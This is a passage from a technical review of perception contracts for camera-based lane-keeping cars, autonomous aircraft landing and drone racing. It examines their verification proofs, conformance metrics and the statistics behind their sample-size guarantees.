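| ρ = 1.0, 2.8 m/s | four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 s |
| ρ = 1.0, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | two | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 s |
| ρ = 1.0, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 s |

The table gives 26 for the fourth row, but the paper's text reports contracts in all 30 safe regions for the four-feature version, at both constant and varying speed. The 26 is probably right, because a later comparison in the same paper gives 33 contracts for this case, which is 26 plus 7.

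If the results for varying speed are correct, the four missing contracts exist and the search at 2.8 m/s failed to find them. Any region that is safe at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s is also safe at 2.8 m/s, and both cases have 30 safe regions, so the regions must be the same. Perceptor found a contract for the whole speed range in each of the 30, and those contracts also work at 2.8 m/s.

For the crop robot, 7,733 pairs fall into 14 safe and 11 unsafe regions. Both versions found contracts in all the safe regions. The two-feature version found contracts in only 4 of the unsafe regions, while the four-feature version found them in all 11. This fits the idea that a contract in an unsafe region has to depend on the true state.

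The robot's requirement is also better than in 2022. The new measure is √((3d + 0.75ψ)² + (2ψ)²), again with ρ = 1.0, and its largest value among the starting states is 1.02. A robot whose measure stays below 1.02 is never more than 37 cm from the middle of the row or 29.4 degrees out of line. Both figures are just inside the limits of 38 cm and 30 degrees, so the requirement keeps the robot off the plants.

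However, the sampling range for the robot's images is doubtful. Astorga and colleagues give headings of up to 15 degrees, but a bad estimate would then be possible only in two corners of the range, which cannot account for 11 unsafe regions. Headings of up to 30 degrees, as in the 2022 study, would fit the counts much better.

### Test drives and a second meaning of "precision"

To test whether the contracts hold beyond the training images, Astorga and colleagues ran 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. Every drive gave at least 400 new pairs, for a total of at least 320,000. The crop robot made 400 runs of 10 seconds each. The researchers labelled the new pairs with Gurobi and measured how often the contract matched the label by accepting a good pair or rejecting a bad one, a share they call "precision".

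In the 2022 study, "precision" meant the conformance rate, and in its preprint Hsieh and colleagues called an abstraction precise if it was close to the real perception system. The 2023 precision figure can be high even if the network rarely conforms to the contract. In a region where every estimate is bad, for example, a contract that rejects everything has a precision of 100% and a conformance rate of zero. Since a correct contract accepts no bad pairs, the conformance rate is the precision minus the share of bad pairs, which the result tables don't give.

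With the relaxed requirement, the car's contracts had 99.9% precision in safe regions. In unsafe regions, their precision was 79.6% with two features and 88.6% with four. The robot's contracts had 100% precision in safe regions, and 83.3% and 99.5% in unsafe ones. With the strict requirement, three of the car's four precision figures were just above 90%, but the four-feature contracts in unsafe regions agreed with the label in only 54% of cases.

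The 99.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a working controller steers the car towards the middle of the lane, where no estimate can break the relaxed requirement. The learner has only good pairs there, so its first formula accepts everything and automatically agrees with the labels. Even so, the exact figure of 99.91% means that the contract misjudges about one estimate in 1,100. At 20 estimates a second, that is roughly one error a minute, but the safety proof holds only if there are none.

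Astorga and colleagues also compare their learned contracts with the discs from 2022, using the relaxed requirement and test images from uniformly sampled positions. Computing the discs took 5 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for the learned contracts, and the 2022 tool produced a contract in all 40 regions. In unsafe regions, however, the discs contained only 51% of the good training pairs on average, and none in the worst region, while the learned contracts contained all of them. On the test images, average precision in unsafe regions was 57% for the discs and about 96% for the learned contracts.

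The formulas' advantage is plausible, but the comparison seems to favour them. The discs came from images of one road type, while the test images came from three. The formulas' counts and average times match those of the main experiment exactly, so the formulas are probably the contracts learned on all three road types. Their averages must also leave out the regions where Perceptor found no contract, because the lowest coverage given for any unsafe region is 100% even though two unsafe regions have no two-feature contract.

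### Failures in the training images and an unproved step

Perceptor finds contracts for the car, although Astorga and colleagues write that both systems are "evidently not safe" with their current networks. When the car is at the edge of the road and its camera faces away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. Some of the training images already show this.

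In a region with such images, Perceptor requires only that the formula accept the good pairs. The resulting contract correctly describes what the controller tolerates, but LaneNet violates it on images the researchers already have. Since the car may start in these regions, the composition theorem's premise is false for the full set of starting states, and further testing cannot make it true.

Starting closer to the centre doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the relaxed requirement allows a car with V below 1.0 to drift out to one metre, into the regions at the edge. It also permits headings far outside the sampled range. A proof for a smaller set of starting states would need a requirement that keeps the car inside the safe regions.

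The proof of correctness also has a gap. Gurobi approximates the trigonometric functions in the steering rule and computes with rounded numbers, so it sometimes returns a supposed counterexample that the formula already excludes. Astorga and colleagues check each counterexample with Z3, a solver for logical formulas, and accept the contract if Gurobi returns only spurious ones. They concede that they have not technically proved the contract safe in these cases, and they don't report how many contracts they accepted this way.

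When Gurobi returns a spurious counterexample, it has neither found a real violation of the contract nor ruled one out. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues guarded against solver error by checking every finished contract with CBMC. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues write in their 2025 survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that the contracts from both studies always satisfy correctness, but this claim is too strong for the 2023 contracts.

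### Checking the contract during a test drive

Astorga and colleagues propose using the contracts to monitor test drives. Checking a pair takes about 0.003 seconds, fast enough for a moving car, but it requires the ground truth, so the car needs accurate position sensors or a specially equipped track. They argue that checking the contract reveals more than using the same equipment only to check whether V stays within its limit, because the contract tests whether the estimate would be safe under all conditions in the vehicle model, not just those of the current drive.

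The car's equations reproduce the effect. Suppose the car is 1.1 m to the left of the centre and parallel to the lane. LaneNet gets the offset right but reports that the car points 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) inwards. At 2.5 m/s the controller still steers very slightly inwards, and the car moves 2 mm closer to the centre. At 3.0 m/s the Stanley rule corrects the offset less strongly, so the same estimate makes the car steer outwards and move 2 mm further away. A monitor that checks only V during the slow drive would not flag this estimate, but a correct contract for the whole speed range must reject it.

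Astorga and colleagues give an example of an actual LaneNet error. A car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller keeps the heading instead of steering right. This breaks the requirement at higher speed but not at low speed.

They make the same argument for a drive on a dry road, claiming that the contract would also cover a wet one. Their vehicle model doesn't support this claim because it includes neither skidding nor road wetness. The contracts cover only speeds between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. A different road surface would also change the camera image, and checking the current estimate cannot show what LaneNet would have returned for that image.

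Mitra and colleagues consider the contracts of limited use for monitoring a car in ordinary traffic, because it has no ground truth to check against. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem by working in the other direction, from an estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of those states. They learn these sets from about 5,000 pairs recorded in a driving simulator, using a Bayesian neural network, which returns a spread of answers instead of a single one.

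The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Without the correction, 45 runs ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The correction prevented this in 33 of those runs. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set. On separate test data, the inferred set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The method needs no ground truth while driving, but it still depends on a conformance condition that the inferred sets do not always meet.

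## Aircraft landing and drone racing with bounds fitted to observed errors

The two lane-keeping studies derive the permitted errors from the controller and then measure how often the network's estimates stay within them. In 2023 Li and colleagues reversed this order for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that races through gates. They measure the errors first, fit a contract that contains most of them, and compute whether a vehicle with errors of that size could leave its corridor. If it could, their algorithm, DaRePC ("Data and Requirement Guided Perception Contract"), drops some of the lighting or weather conditions, fits a new contract to the rest and repeats the check.

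The remaining conditions form the operating design domain, the range in which the designers claim the system works. A manufacturer normally declares this range first and then tests inside it, but here the analysis produces it. Quanta Magazine's statement that the team determined how much error perception introduces fits this method better than the lane-keeping methods.

### A position worked out from points on the runway

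The landing system, AutoLand, is meant for airports without an instrument landing system, the expensive ground equipment that guides aircraft down by radio. U-Net, a neural network that labels images pixel by pixel, finds certain points on the runway in an image from a camera at the front of the aircraft. A standard geometric method called perspective-n-point then computes the camera's position and orientation from where these points appear in the image and their known locations on the ground. The percept consists of three position coordinates relative to the touchdown point, the yaw angle ψ (left or right), and the pitch angle θ (up or down). The perception code is the real code, but the aircraft and the images come from a simulator.

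The reference path starts 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees. The aircraft follows it at 10 m/s, far slower than an airliner, so the approach takes almost four minutes. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and it has to break off the landing if it leaves them.

In the equations of motion the aircraft always travels exactly where its nose points:

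x′ = x + v·cos ψ·cos θ·δt

y′ = y + v·sin ψ·cos θ·δt

z′ = z + v·sin θ·δt

The paper omits the speed v from the third line, which must be a misprint, because the aircraft would then sink by only 5 cm a second and never reach the ground. The equations have no term for wind. In a crosswind, a real aircraft has to turn its nose into the wind to stay in line with the runway, which changes its motion and the camera's view.

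The controller sets an acceleration, a yaw rate and a pitch rate. At 10 m/s and for small angles, the printed formulas for the two turn rates reduce to

yaw rate = 1.1·(yaw error) + 0.1·(sideways error)

pitch rate = (pitch error) + 0.001·(height error)

with angles in radians and distances in metres. These gains determine which perception errors matter. If the yaw estimate is constantly 1 degree off, the two terms in the first line balance when the aircraft is 19 cm to one side of the path, which is harmless. If the pitch estimate is constantly 1 degree off, the second line balances only when the aircraft is about 17 m too high or too low. The approach is long enough for most of that deviation to develop. A contract for this controller can therefore be generous about yaw but has to be very strict about pitch.

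Pitch is also hard to estimate from a camera at this distance. When the aircraft is 2.3 km out, either climbing 40 m or tilting the nose by 1 degree shifts the runway in the image by about 1 degree. Perspective-n-point can distinguish them only by small changes in the runway's shape in the image.

### The centre and the radius both come from data

To fit a contract, the algorithm draws states and environments from a probability distribution that the user chooses, renders an image for each and runs the perception software on it. Regression then gives a centre for each state, as in the 2022 lane-keeping study. To find the radius, the algorithm applies quantile regression to the distances between the estimates and the centre. This fits a curve that a chosen share of the distances, say 91%, fall below, and the curve gives the radius for each state.

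The user sets a target conformance rate, a gap ε between the measured rate and the true one, and a small probability δ of being wrong about that gap. The radius has to contain the target share plus ε. Li and colleagues use the same fitting step in their 2025 paper and give the number of samples as

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

In the landing study, the target is 90%, the gap is 1% and δ is 0.1%. These values give an n of about 34,500, which the study rounds up to 40,000.

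A contract with bounds fitted to observed errors meets its conformance target almost by construction. If the network were twice as inaccurate, the radius would roughly double and the conformance rate would still be near 91%. The landing contract's 92.4% rate is therefore a poor measure of the perception software's quality. Better software gives a smaller radius, but the radius matters only in determining whether the computed reachable set fits inside the corridor.

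A higher rate also makes the correctness proof harder, because the contract must allow for larger errors. If the errors in one quantity followed a bell curve, a radius of 1.04 standard deviations would contain 70% of them, 1.64 would contain 90%, and 3.29 would contain 99.9%. With a target of zero, the radius could shrink to nothing, and the proof would be the textbook one for perfect perception around the centre. A domain found by this method is therefore meaningful only together with the rate its contract was built for.

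### Splitting the starting states and dropping environments

DaRePC begins with the full range of environments, a contract fitted to all of them and a queue that contains the set of starting states. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set of starting states from the queue and compute its reachable set under the current contract.
2. If the reachable set stays inside the corridor at all times, this set of starting states has passed.
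3. If at some moment the whole reachable set lies outside the corridor, stop and return these starting states and the current environments as a counterexample.
4. If the reachable set lies partly outside, cut the starting states in two and put both halves in the queue. Remove some environments, fit a new contract to the rest and continue.

When the queue is empty, the algorithm returns the last contract and the remaining environments. Cutting the set of starting states helps because a smaller set gives a tighter reachable set. Removing environments helps because the remaining errors are smaller, which makes the radius smaller.

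The removal step discards environments in which the estimates are far from the truth. It keeps a nominal environment, in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state, and if repeated forever it would leave only that one. Mitra and colleagues explain in their survey that the procedure needs such an environment to converge. Because the step depends on the size of the error and not on whether the error would push the aircraft out of its corridor, it can discard harmless environments. It also removes a condition such as glare for the whole approach, even if the glare is a problem only over the last few hundred metres.

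Li and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with an answer, provided that the system satisfies or violates the requirement with some margin and that the contracts converge. Convergence means that, as the environments approach the nominal one, the allowed set in each state shrinks to the single estimate that the software returns for that state in the nominal environment. They tested convergence on 80,000 images with a target of 85%. Three removals left 71,215 of the images and six left 62,638. Each contract lay inside the one before it, and the share of conforming estimates rose from 85.9% to 87.5% and then 89.1%. These results show that the sets get smaller, but not that they shrink to a point. If the regression does not follow the software's output exactly, the sets will keep some radius in any environment.

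The nesting also matters because the loop does not recheck a set of starting states that has passed, even when a later failure leads to a new contract. Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the final contract is correct for all starting states. This follows if the final contract lies inside every earlier one, but the fitting step doesn't guarantee this. Repeating the reachability computation for all the pieces with the final contract would close the gap.

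Verse, a software library for reachability analysis, computes the reachable sets. The proof that the loop ends requires a reachability method whose results tighten as its inputs do, and Li and colleagues note that simulation-based methods satisfy this particularly well. These methods often use sample runs to estimate how quickly neighbouring runs drift apart. When they do, the over-estimate is partly statistical, so the correctness half of the argument also depends on sampling.

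### The landing domain has a hole near normal daylight

The landing study varies two environmental parameters, the ambient light and the angle between the runway and a spotlight that represents the sun. The ambient light ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the angle ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (−6 to 34 degrees). In the nominal environment, the ambient light is 1.0 and the angle is zero. Li and colleagues also studied fog and rain but left those results out for lack of space.

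The first set of starting states is small, covering a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, speeds within 1 cm/s of 10 m/s, and both angles within 0.06 degrees of the reference. For comparison, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for research on automatic landing, covers positions up to 3 degrees to either side, or about 120 m at a distance of 2.3 km.

DaRePC needed 12 rounds of refinement for this box. It removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region close to the nominal brightness, with ambient light between 0.95 and 1.1 and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), where glare made the runway so bright that the network could not find the runway's points. With the sun at the same angles but ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the system worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim light.

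This is the study's most useful result. A manufacturer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would either include the glare patch or exclude good conditions along with it. Using the domain in practice is harder, because an ambient light of 1.0 is a renderer setting, and an aircraft would need a way to measure the actual light on that scale.

For the remaining conditions, the computed reachable set lies inside the corridor, so by Proposition 1 the aircraft is safe if every estimate conforms to the contract. In their survey, Mitra and colleagues classify the guarantee of such methods as non-probabilistic. This is true of the proposition, but the landing contract was only required to contain about nine estimates in ten.

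### Thirty landings inside the domain and ten outside

Li and colleagues then ran 30 simulated landings from random starting states in the box, under random conditions from the domain. Of roughly 30,000 estimates, 29,590 (98.6%) satisfied the contract. The rate is higher than the 92.4% from the fitting step because that step samples the whole region of states, whereas a landing aircraft stays close to its reference path, where the software evidently does better. In lane keeping under the strict requirement, by contrast, driving well lowered the share of estimates that satisfied the contract.

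All 30 aircraft stayed inside the corridor. One left the computed reachable set, which Li and colleagues attribute to estimates outside the contract. There were about 410 violations, an average of almost 14 per landing, so most must not have pushed an aircraft out of the set. The reachable set allows for the worst permitted error at every step, and the errors in a real run add up to much less than that.

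In 10 more landings, run under conditions that the algorithm had removed, the aircraft left the corridor 8 times. This is a useful check because the removal step does not use the corridor. The other two landings stayed inside it, which shows that the algorithm also removes some conditions in which a landing can succeed. Statistical analysis is needed to determine what samples of 30 and 10 can establish.

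The second, larger set of starting states is 30 m long and 40 m high, so the aircraft may begin up to 20 m above or below the reference path. After cutting the starting states 5 times and shrinking the environments 8 times, DaRePC returned a counterexample, a set of starting states and environments for which it predicted that every landing would fail. All 30 simulated landings from that set failed.

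The controller may be causing these failures, rather than the perception software. With the printed gains, it removes a sideways error within seconds but needs about 70 seconds, or 700 m of flight, to halve an error in height. Even with perfect perception, an aircraft that starts 20 m too high would still be 10 m too high after almost a third of the approach, while the boxes around it keep shrinking. Repeating the landings from the same states, with the true values in place of the estimates, would show whether the perception software or the controller is responsible.

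### A drone in a reconstructed laboratory

In the second system, a custom-built quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates in a laboratory while staying inside a pipe-shaped region that passes through them. Li and colleagues built a simulator of the room with Neural Radiance Fields (NeRF), a technique that learns a scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. The simulator can vary the fog from none to heavy and dim the light.

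The drone has 12 state variables: three position coordinates, three angles and the rates of change of all six. The observer estimates only the position and the yaw angle, because onboard sensors can measure roll and pitch. It is a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the drone's state at once. At each step it moves every guess forward using the equations of motion, then favours the guesses that agree with the camera image and discards others. Its estimate is the average of the guesses. The filter receives no information about fog or light.

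Such an observer has memory, which the theorem as written does not cover. Li and colleagues address this by sampling along the reference path, including its sharp turns, so that the filter's history during sampling resembles its history in a race. The contract therefore applies only to flights that stay near that path, because a drone that reached the same point by another route might get a different estimate.

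The table sets the drone's results beside those of the aircraft.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance rate | 90% | 70% |
| Gap ε and error probability δ | 1% and 0.1% | 2% and 1% |
| Samples required | about 34,500 | 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Rate reached in fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rate in test runs inside the domain | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Test runs inside the domain that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
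| Test runs outside the domain that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Li and colleagues chose the lower target because the drone's perception is "highly sensitive". That target lets more than a quarter of the estimates fall outside the contract, and the smaller radius that results makes the reachable set easier to fit into the pipe. The algorithm still needed 23 removals, and the domain it found is a small region around clear air and full light. Both nominal values are at the end of their range, so conditions can vary only towards more fog and less light. In the starting set, position and yaw each vary by only 0.02.

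In all 20 flights inside the domain, the drone stayed within the computed reachable set, and 93.6% of the estimates conformed. The conformance rate raises a doubt about the sampling. Li and colleagues expected samples along the reference path to be distributed much like those of a real flight. The conformance rates for the samples and the flights should then be close, but they differ by 21 percentage points. If fog and light stay fixed during each flight, the 20 flights cover only 20 combinations, so chance may explain part of the difference. Conformance was higher in flight here, but a contract fitted to one distribution could also do worse on another. The paper lists such shifts as a limitation, since its conformance results hold only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use. Tests on the real drone were still to come.

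### Contracts for an aircraft that has to converge

In 2025 Li and colleagues studied the landing system again, this time with a stability requirement. Their new algorithm, DaReLPC, fits the contract in the same way and also removes environments until the proof succeeds. It uses a Lyapunov function instead of a reachable set, so it has no starting states to split, and the proof covers a whole region of states with no end time.

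The camera now estimates only the aircraft's position. Roll, pitch and yaw come from onboard sensors such as gyroscopes, and the model treats them as exact. This removes the pitch angle, the most troublesome part of the 2023 percept, from the contract. The aircraft model is also simpler. The controller sets the speed and turn rates directly, the aircraft responds at once, and there is still no wind.

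The Lyapunov function adds up the errors in position and attitude relative to the reference path:

V = ½(x² + y² + z²) + 5·[(1 − cos φ) + (1 − cos θ) + (1 − cos ψ)]

Here x, y and z are the position errors in metres, and φ, θ and ψ are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target set is defined by a limit of 6.48 on V, which is half of 3.6², and the paper refers to the US Federal Aviation Administration for the 3.6 m. Convergence to the target set does not by itself mean that the aircraft is lined up with the runway, because the set allows large attitude errors. An aircraft exactly on the path could have a yaw error of 107 degrees, so that it pointed partly backwards, and V would still be within the limit.

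To check a contract, DaReLPC divides the region of states into a fine grid. For each cell, it computes an upper bound on the rate at which V changes, assuming the worst estimate that the contract allows. It uses CROWN, a tool that encloses complicated functions between linear bounds and that researchers mostly use to analyse neural networks. DaReLPC applies CROWN to the equations of motion, the controller and the contract, but not to the vision network, which it can only sample. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target set, V decreases there and the contract passes. Otherwise, DaReLPC removes environments and fits the contract again.

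The study uses images from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023, and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The researchers vary the brightness of the Google Earth views between 0.6 and 1 and the amount of snow between 0 and 0.4, with full brightness and no snow as the nominal environment. Li and colleagues report that DaReLPC found a contract and an operating domain for both sources, and that the domains are again irregular in shape. These results do not establish how well either kind of image represents a real approach.

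They also state a theorem that the algorithm's output is always a Lyapunov perception contract. The theorem holds for correctness, but conformance has to be assumed because the fitting step is designed to contain only a chosen share of samples. Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper was stated more carefully and covered only correctness.

### Where the decrease condition stops working

The correctness half also has a difficulty. Suppose the aircraft flies parallel to the reference path with the right attitude, level with its reference point but 5 m to the left. V is then 12.5, clearly outside the target set. Flying parallel to the path keeps the sideways error constant, and starting to turn doesn't change V at first because 1 − cos ψ has zero slope at ψ = 0. The rate of change of V is therefore exactly zero, whatever the camera output or the controller's response. This violates the paper's condition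 that V must fall by at least 0.001 per second everywhere outside the target set.

As printed, the condition fails in this state even with perfect perception, and it also fails for any aircraft whose only deviation is in height. Any region of states that passes the check must exclude all such states, unless the computation differed from the printed formulas. With perfect perception, the standard remedy is LaSalle's invariance principle, which proves convergence when V sometimes stays constant but never increases. But errors in camera-based position estimates can make V increase. If the aircraft in the example is also slightly behind its reference point and the software places it slightly ahead, the controller slows it down, which widens the gap and increases V.

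With the controller's printed gains, a 1 m error in the height estimate changes the commanded pitch rate by 2 radians (115 degrees) per second. The model can follow such a command because it does not limit turn rates, but a real aircraft could not.

Even where V decreases as required, the proof guarantees little about a single landing. An aircraft that starts 10 m off the path with the right attitude has a V of 50. If V fell at the required minimum of 0.001 per second, it would take 12 hours to reach 6.48, and the approach lasts only 230 seconds. V may fall much faster, but the condition doesn't require it to. During those 230 seconds, the proof guarantees only that V never grows, so the position error never exceeds 10 m. The 2023 analysis covers far fewer starting states, but its reachable set bounds the aircraft's position at each moment up to touchdown.

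## What the sample counts prove

The safety theorem applies only if every estimate conforms to the contract, but the studies measured only the share that conformed under one sampling distribution. A standard inequality gives a lower bound on the true share from the measured one, but a share below 100% does not satisfy the theorem's premise. The inequality also holds only under conditions that the landing study does not fully meet.

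### What a rate of 90% leaves open

Li and colleagues assume that the observer is deterministic, so the same state in the same environment always gives the same estimate. A conformance rate of 90% therefore means that the observer breaks the contract every time in situations that together account for 10% of the sampling distribution, rather than having a one in ten chance of breaking it in any situation the aircraft meets.

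Those situations could lie anywhere. If the distribution draws distances evenly over the 2.3 km approach, a contract could fail on every image from the last 230 m and still reach 90%. Quantile regression makes this less likely because it lets the radius grow where the errors are large. But it only targets the share over all samples, and a simple curve can be too low in one stretch and too high in another. The map of the landing domain shows a separate rate for each patch of light and sun angle, so it would reveal failures concentrated in certain light but not in one stretch of the approach.

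More samples alone do not prove that every state conforms. Even if every sample conforms, the true rate may be slightly below 100%, and a single nonconforming state on the aircraft's path would break the induction. Extending the result from the samples to every state also requires some knowledge of the observer, such as a limit on how much its estimate can change between neighbouring states. None of these studies establishes such a limit.

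The landing algorithm's target cannot be full conformance. Its radius has to contain the target share plus the gap, and that sum cannot exceed 100%, so a gap of 1% limits the target to 99%. But the proof that the algorithm always ends with a correct answer (Theorem 2) assumes conformance, which it takes to mean that the estimate lies in M(x) for all states and environments.

### Where the sample sizes come from

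Hsieh and colleagues and both papers by Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, and its derivation shows what it assumes. Take a contract that is fixed in advance and n independent samples. Let Z be 1 if an estimate conforms and 0 if it doesn't, so that each Z has mean p, the true rate. Let p̂ be the measured share. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the chance that p̂ is too high by t or more:

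P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[ e^(s·Σ(Z − p)) ]

Because the samples are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n expectations. Each is at most e^(s²/8), by a lemma that needs only that Z stays within an interval of length 1. This gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt + ns²/8)

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t gives the published bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

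p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Halving the gap takes four times as many samples. Confidence is much cheaper, since going from 90% to 99.9% only triples the number.

The bound is looser than necessary when almost all estimates conform, because it has to hold for every p, including values near 50%, where measured shares vary most. When no sample violates the contract, the calculation can be exact. If the violation rate is q, n independent samples all conform with probability (1 − q)^n. One can reject any q for which this probability is below δ, which leaves violation rates up to about ln(1/δ)/n. The table compares the two bounds.

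| Case | Samples | Confidence | Gap by Hoeffding | Highest violation rate left if all samples conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, one cell | 300 | 90% | 6.2 points | 0.76% |
| Lane keeping, 160 cells together | 300 per cell | 90% | 11.1 points | 2.4% |
| Drone racing | 5,756 | 99% | 2.0 points | 0.08% |
| Landing, required number | 34,539 | 99.9% | 1.0 point | 0.02% |
| Landing, number used | 40,000 | 99.9% | 0.93 points | 0.017% |

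The published figures agree with the formula. Hsieh and colleagues give 0.062 for 300 images, and the landing study's figure of 34,000 samples is the table's 34,539, rounded. If the landing study's contract had been fixed in advance, the measured 92.4% would support a true rate of at least 91.5%.

### One cell or 160 cells

The 2022 bound of 6.2 points applies to one cell chosen before looking at the results. The heat maps have up to 160 cells, so at 90% confidence per cell, the bound could be wrong in as many as 16 of them on average. A reader who picks dark green cells will also tend to pick ones that scored well by luck.

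The simplest way to make a statement about all 160 cells together is the union bound, which divides the permitted error probability among the cells. Each cell then gets δ = 0.1/160, and the gap grows from 6.2 to 11.1 points. A measured 90% supports a true rate of at least 83.8% in a single cell, but only 78.9% if the statement has to hold for all cells at once. Reducing the gap to 6.2 points again would take about 960 images per cell, or about 154,000 in total instead of 48,000.

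This affects the introduction's claim about cells where conformance exceeds 90%. To show with Hoeffding's bound that the true rate in one cell is above 90%, at least 289 of its 300 images must conform. For all cells together, even 300 out of 300 would not be enough, because the margin of 11.1 percentage points leaves a lower bound of 88.9%. An exact binomial calculation requires only about 278 conforming images for a single cell, and a perfect score would give a lower bound of 97.6% for all cells together. So 300 images per cell can show high conformance on a map, but only in cells with very few violations.

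### Fitting and measuring on the same samples

The derivation requires a contract that does not depend on the samples, but the landing algorithm applies the bound to the same samples it used to fit the centre and the radius. In an extreme case, the centre curve is flexible enough to pass through every sampled estimate, so all the distances and the radius are zero. The measured conformance is then 100%, even though almost every new estimate lies outside the contract.

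In the mildest case, where the centre is fixed in advance and the radius is a single number, reusing the samples does not weaken the bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all possible radii at once, with the same formula as Hoeffding's. The landing contract lies somewhere between the mildest and worst cases because both its centre and its radius vary with the state. If each curve has only a few coefficients, 40,000 samples should leave little room for overfitting, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't prove this.

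A uniform bound repairs the argument without new data because it holds for every contract the fit could have returned. With K candidates, the gap is √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ), which is 1.6 points for 40,000 samples and a million candidates. A contract with 20 coefficients, each stored as a 32-bit number, is one of 2^640 candidates, which raises the gap to 7.5 points. The landing contract's guaranteed rate would then drop to about 85%, below its 90% target. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since a uniform bound has to allow for the worst candidate.

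Using held-out data is simpler. If researchers fit the contract on one set of samples and measure conformance on another, Hoeffding's bound applies without modification. In a simulator, this takes some computing time. Hsieh and colleagues did this in 2022 with a separate test set for every cell, so their figure of 0.062 is sound for a single cell. The later papers use a weaker procedure.

Split conformal prediction also uses the second set of samples to adjust the radius. It divides each of the m samples' distances from the centre by the fitted radius and sorts the ratios. For a 90% target, it takes the ratio at rank 0.9·(m + 1), rounded up, and multiplies the radius by that ratio in every state. The ratio for a new sample from the same distribution is equally likely to land at any of the m + 1 ranks, so the new estimate falls within the adjusted radius with a probability of at least 90%.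 This guarantee holds for any fit, and a poor fit only makes the radius larger.

That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. To have 99.9% confidence of at least 90% coverage from the set one actually has, one needs a slightly higher rank, about 18,130 instead of 18,001 for 20,000 calibration samples. The result is still a rate over one sampling distribution and does not cover every state.

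The search for a domain adds another form of reuse, because it stops at the first contract that passes the correctness check. A contract whose radius came out too small by chance passes more easily, so the search is more likely to stop at one. The drone study went through 23 rounds and so produced 24 contracts, each with a 1% chance of missing its target. For a search limited in advance to 24 contracts, the chance that the final one misses is at most 24% by the union bound. For the 13 landing contracts, at 0.1% each, the limit is 1.3%. Testing the final contract once on fresh samples would avoid this problem.

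### Fourteen violations per landing

The test landings averaged almost 14 violations each, in about 1,000 estimates per landing. If violations were independent, only about one landing in a million would have none. But violations surely cluster, because consecutive images look alike. Li and colleagues report only the total, so a few bad landings could in principle account for most of the violations. Unless they do, the theorem's premise fails in a typical landing.

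Clustering also makes the measured rate of 98.6% less certain. The 30,000 estimates come from only 30 landings, each with one starting state and one combination of light and sun angle. With 30,000 independent samples, Hoeffding's gap would be 0.7 points at 95% confidence. Treating each landing as a single sample, whose value is its share of conforming estimates, widens the gap to 22 points and lowers the guaranteed minimum for the average rate to 76%. The true uncertainty is presumably much smaller, but these landings are not enough to determine how much smaller.

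Astorga and colleagues have the same issue with their test drives and give no confidence bound. For a rate averaged over complete drives, the measured rate would be within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence if all 320,000 pairs were independent, but only within 4.3 points if just the 800 drives are independent.

The premise holds throughout a landing only if all 1,000 perception estimates conform. For a 95% chance of this, the violation rate can be at most about 1 in 19,500, assuming independence. Showing this at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 135,000 samples if none is a violation, or about 180,000 if one is.

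The assumption that frames are independent hardly matters here. Even if they are dependent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 frames is at most 1,000 times the violation rate per frame. A rate of 1 in 20,000 is therefore low enough to keep that chance at or below 5%, and about 138,000 samples without a violation are enough to establish that the rate is no higher. The samples must still be independent and come from the same distribution as the images in flight.

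A simulator can easily produce that many images, since the landing study already used 40,000. The bigger obstacle is that the contract would need a larger radius. If errors followed a bell curve, a radius that leaves out 1 estimate in 20,000 would be about two and a half times as large as one that leaves out 1 in 10. Errors from a network that sometimes fails to find the runway probably have a heavier tail. The correctness proof would have to work with the larger radius, and the landing algorithm needed 12 rounds of removals even with the smaller one.

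### What 30 safe landings establish

All 30 landings stayed in the corridor. If the true failure rate is r, this happens with probability (1 − r)^30, which is above 5% for every r up to 9.5%. The test therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of almost one in ten under the conditions the algorithm approved. For the drone's 20 successful flights, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 landings without a failure.

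The same small samples are strong evidence that the choice of domain matters. Eight of the ten landings outside the domain failed, and none of the 30 inside it did. If the domain made no difference, the chance of all eight failures falling outside it would be about 1 in 1.7 million.

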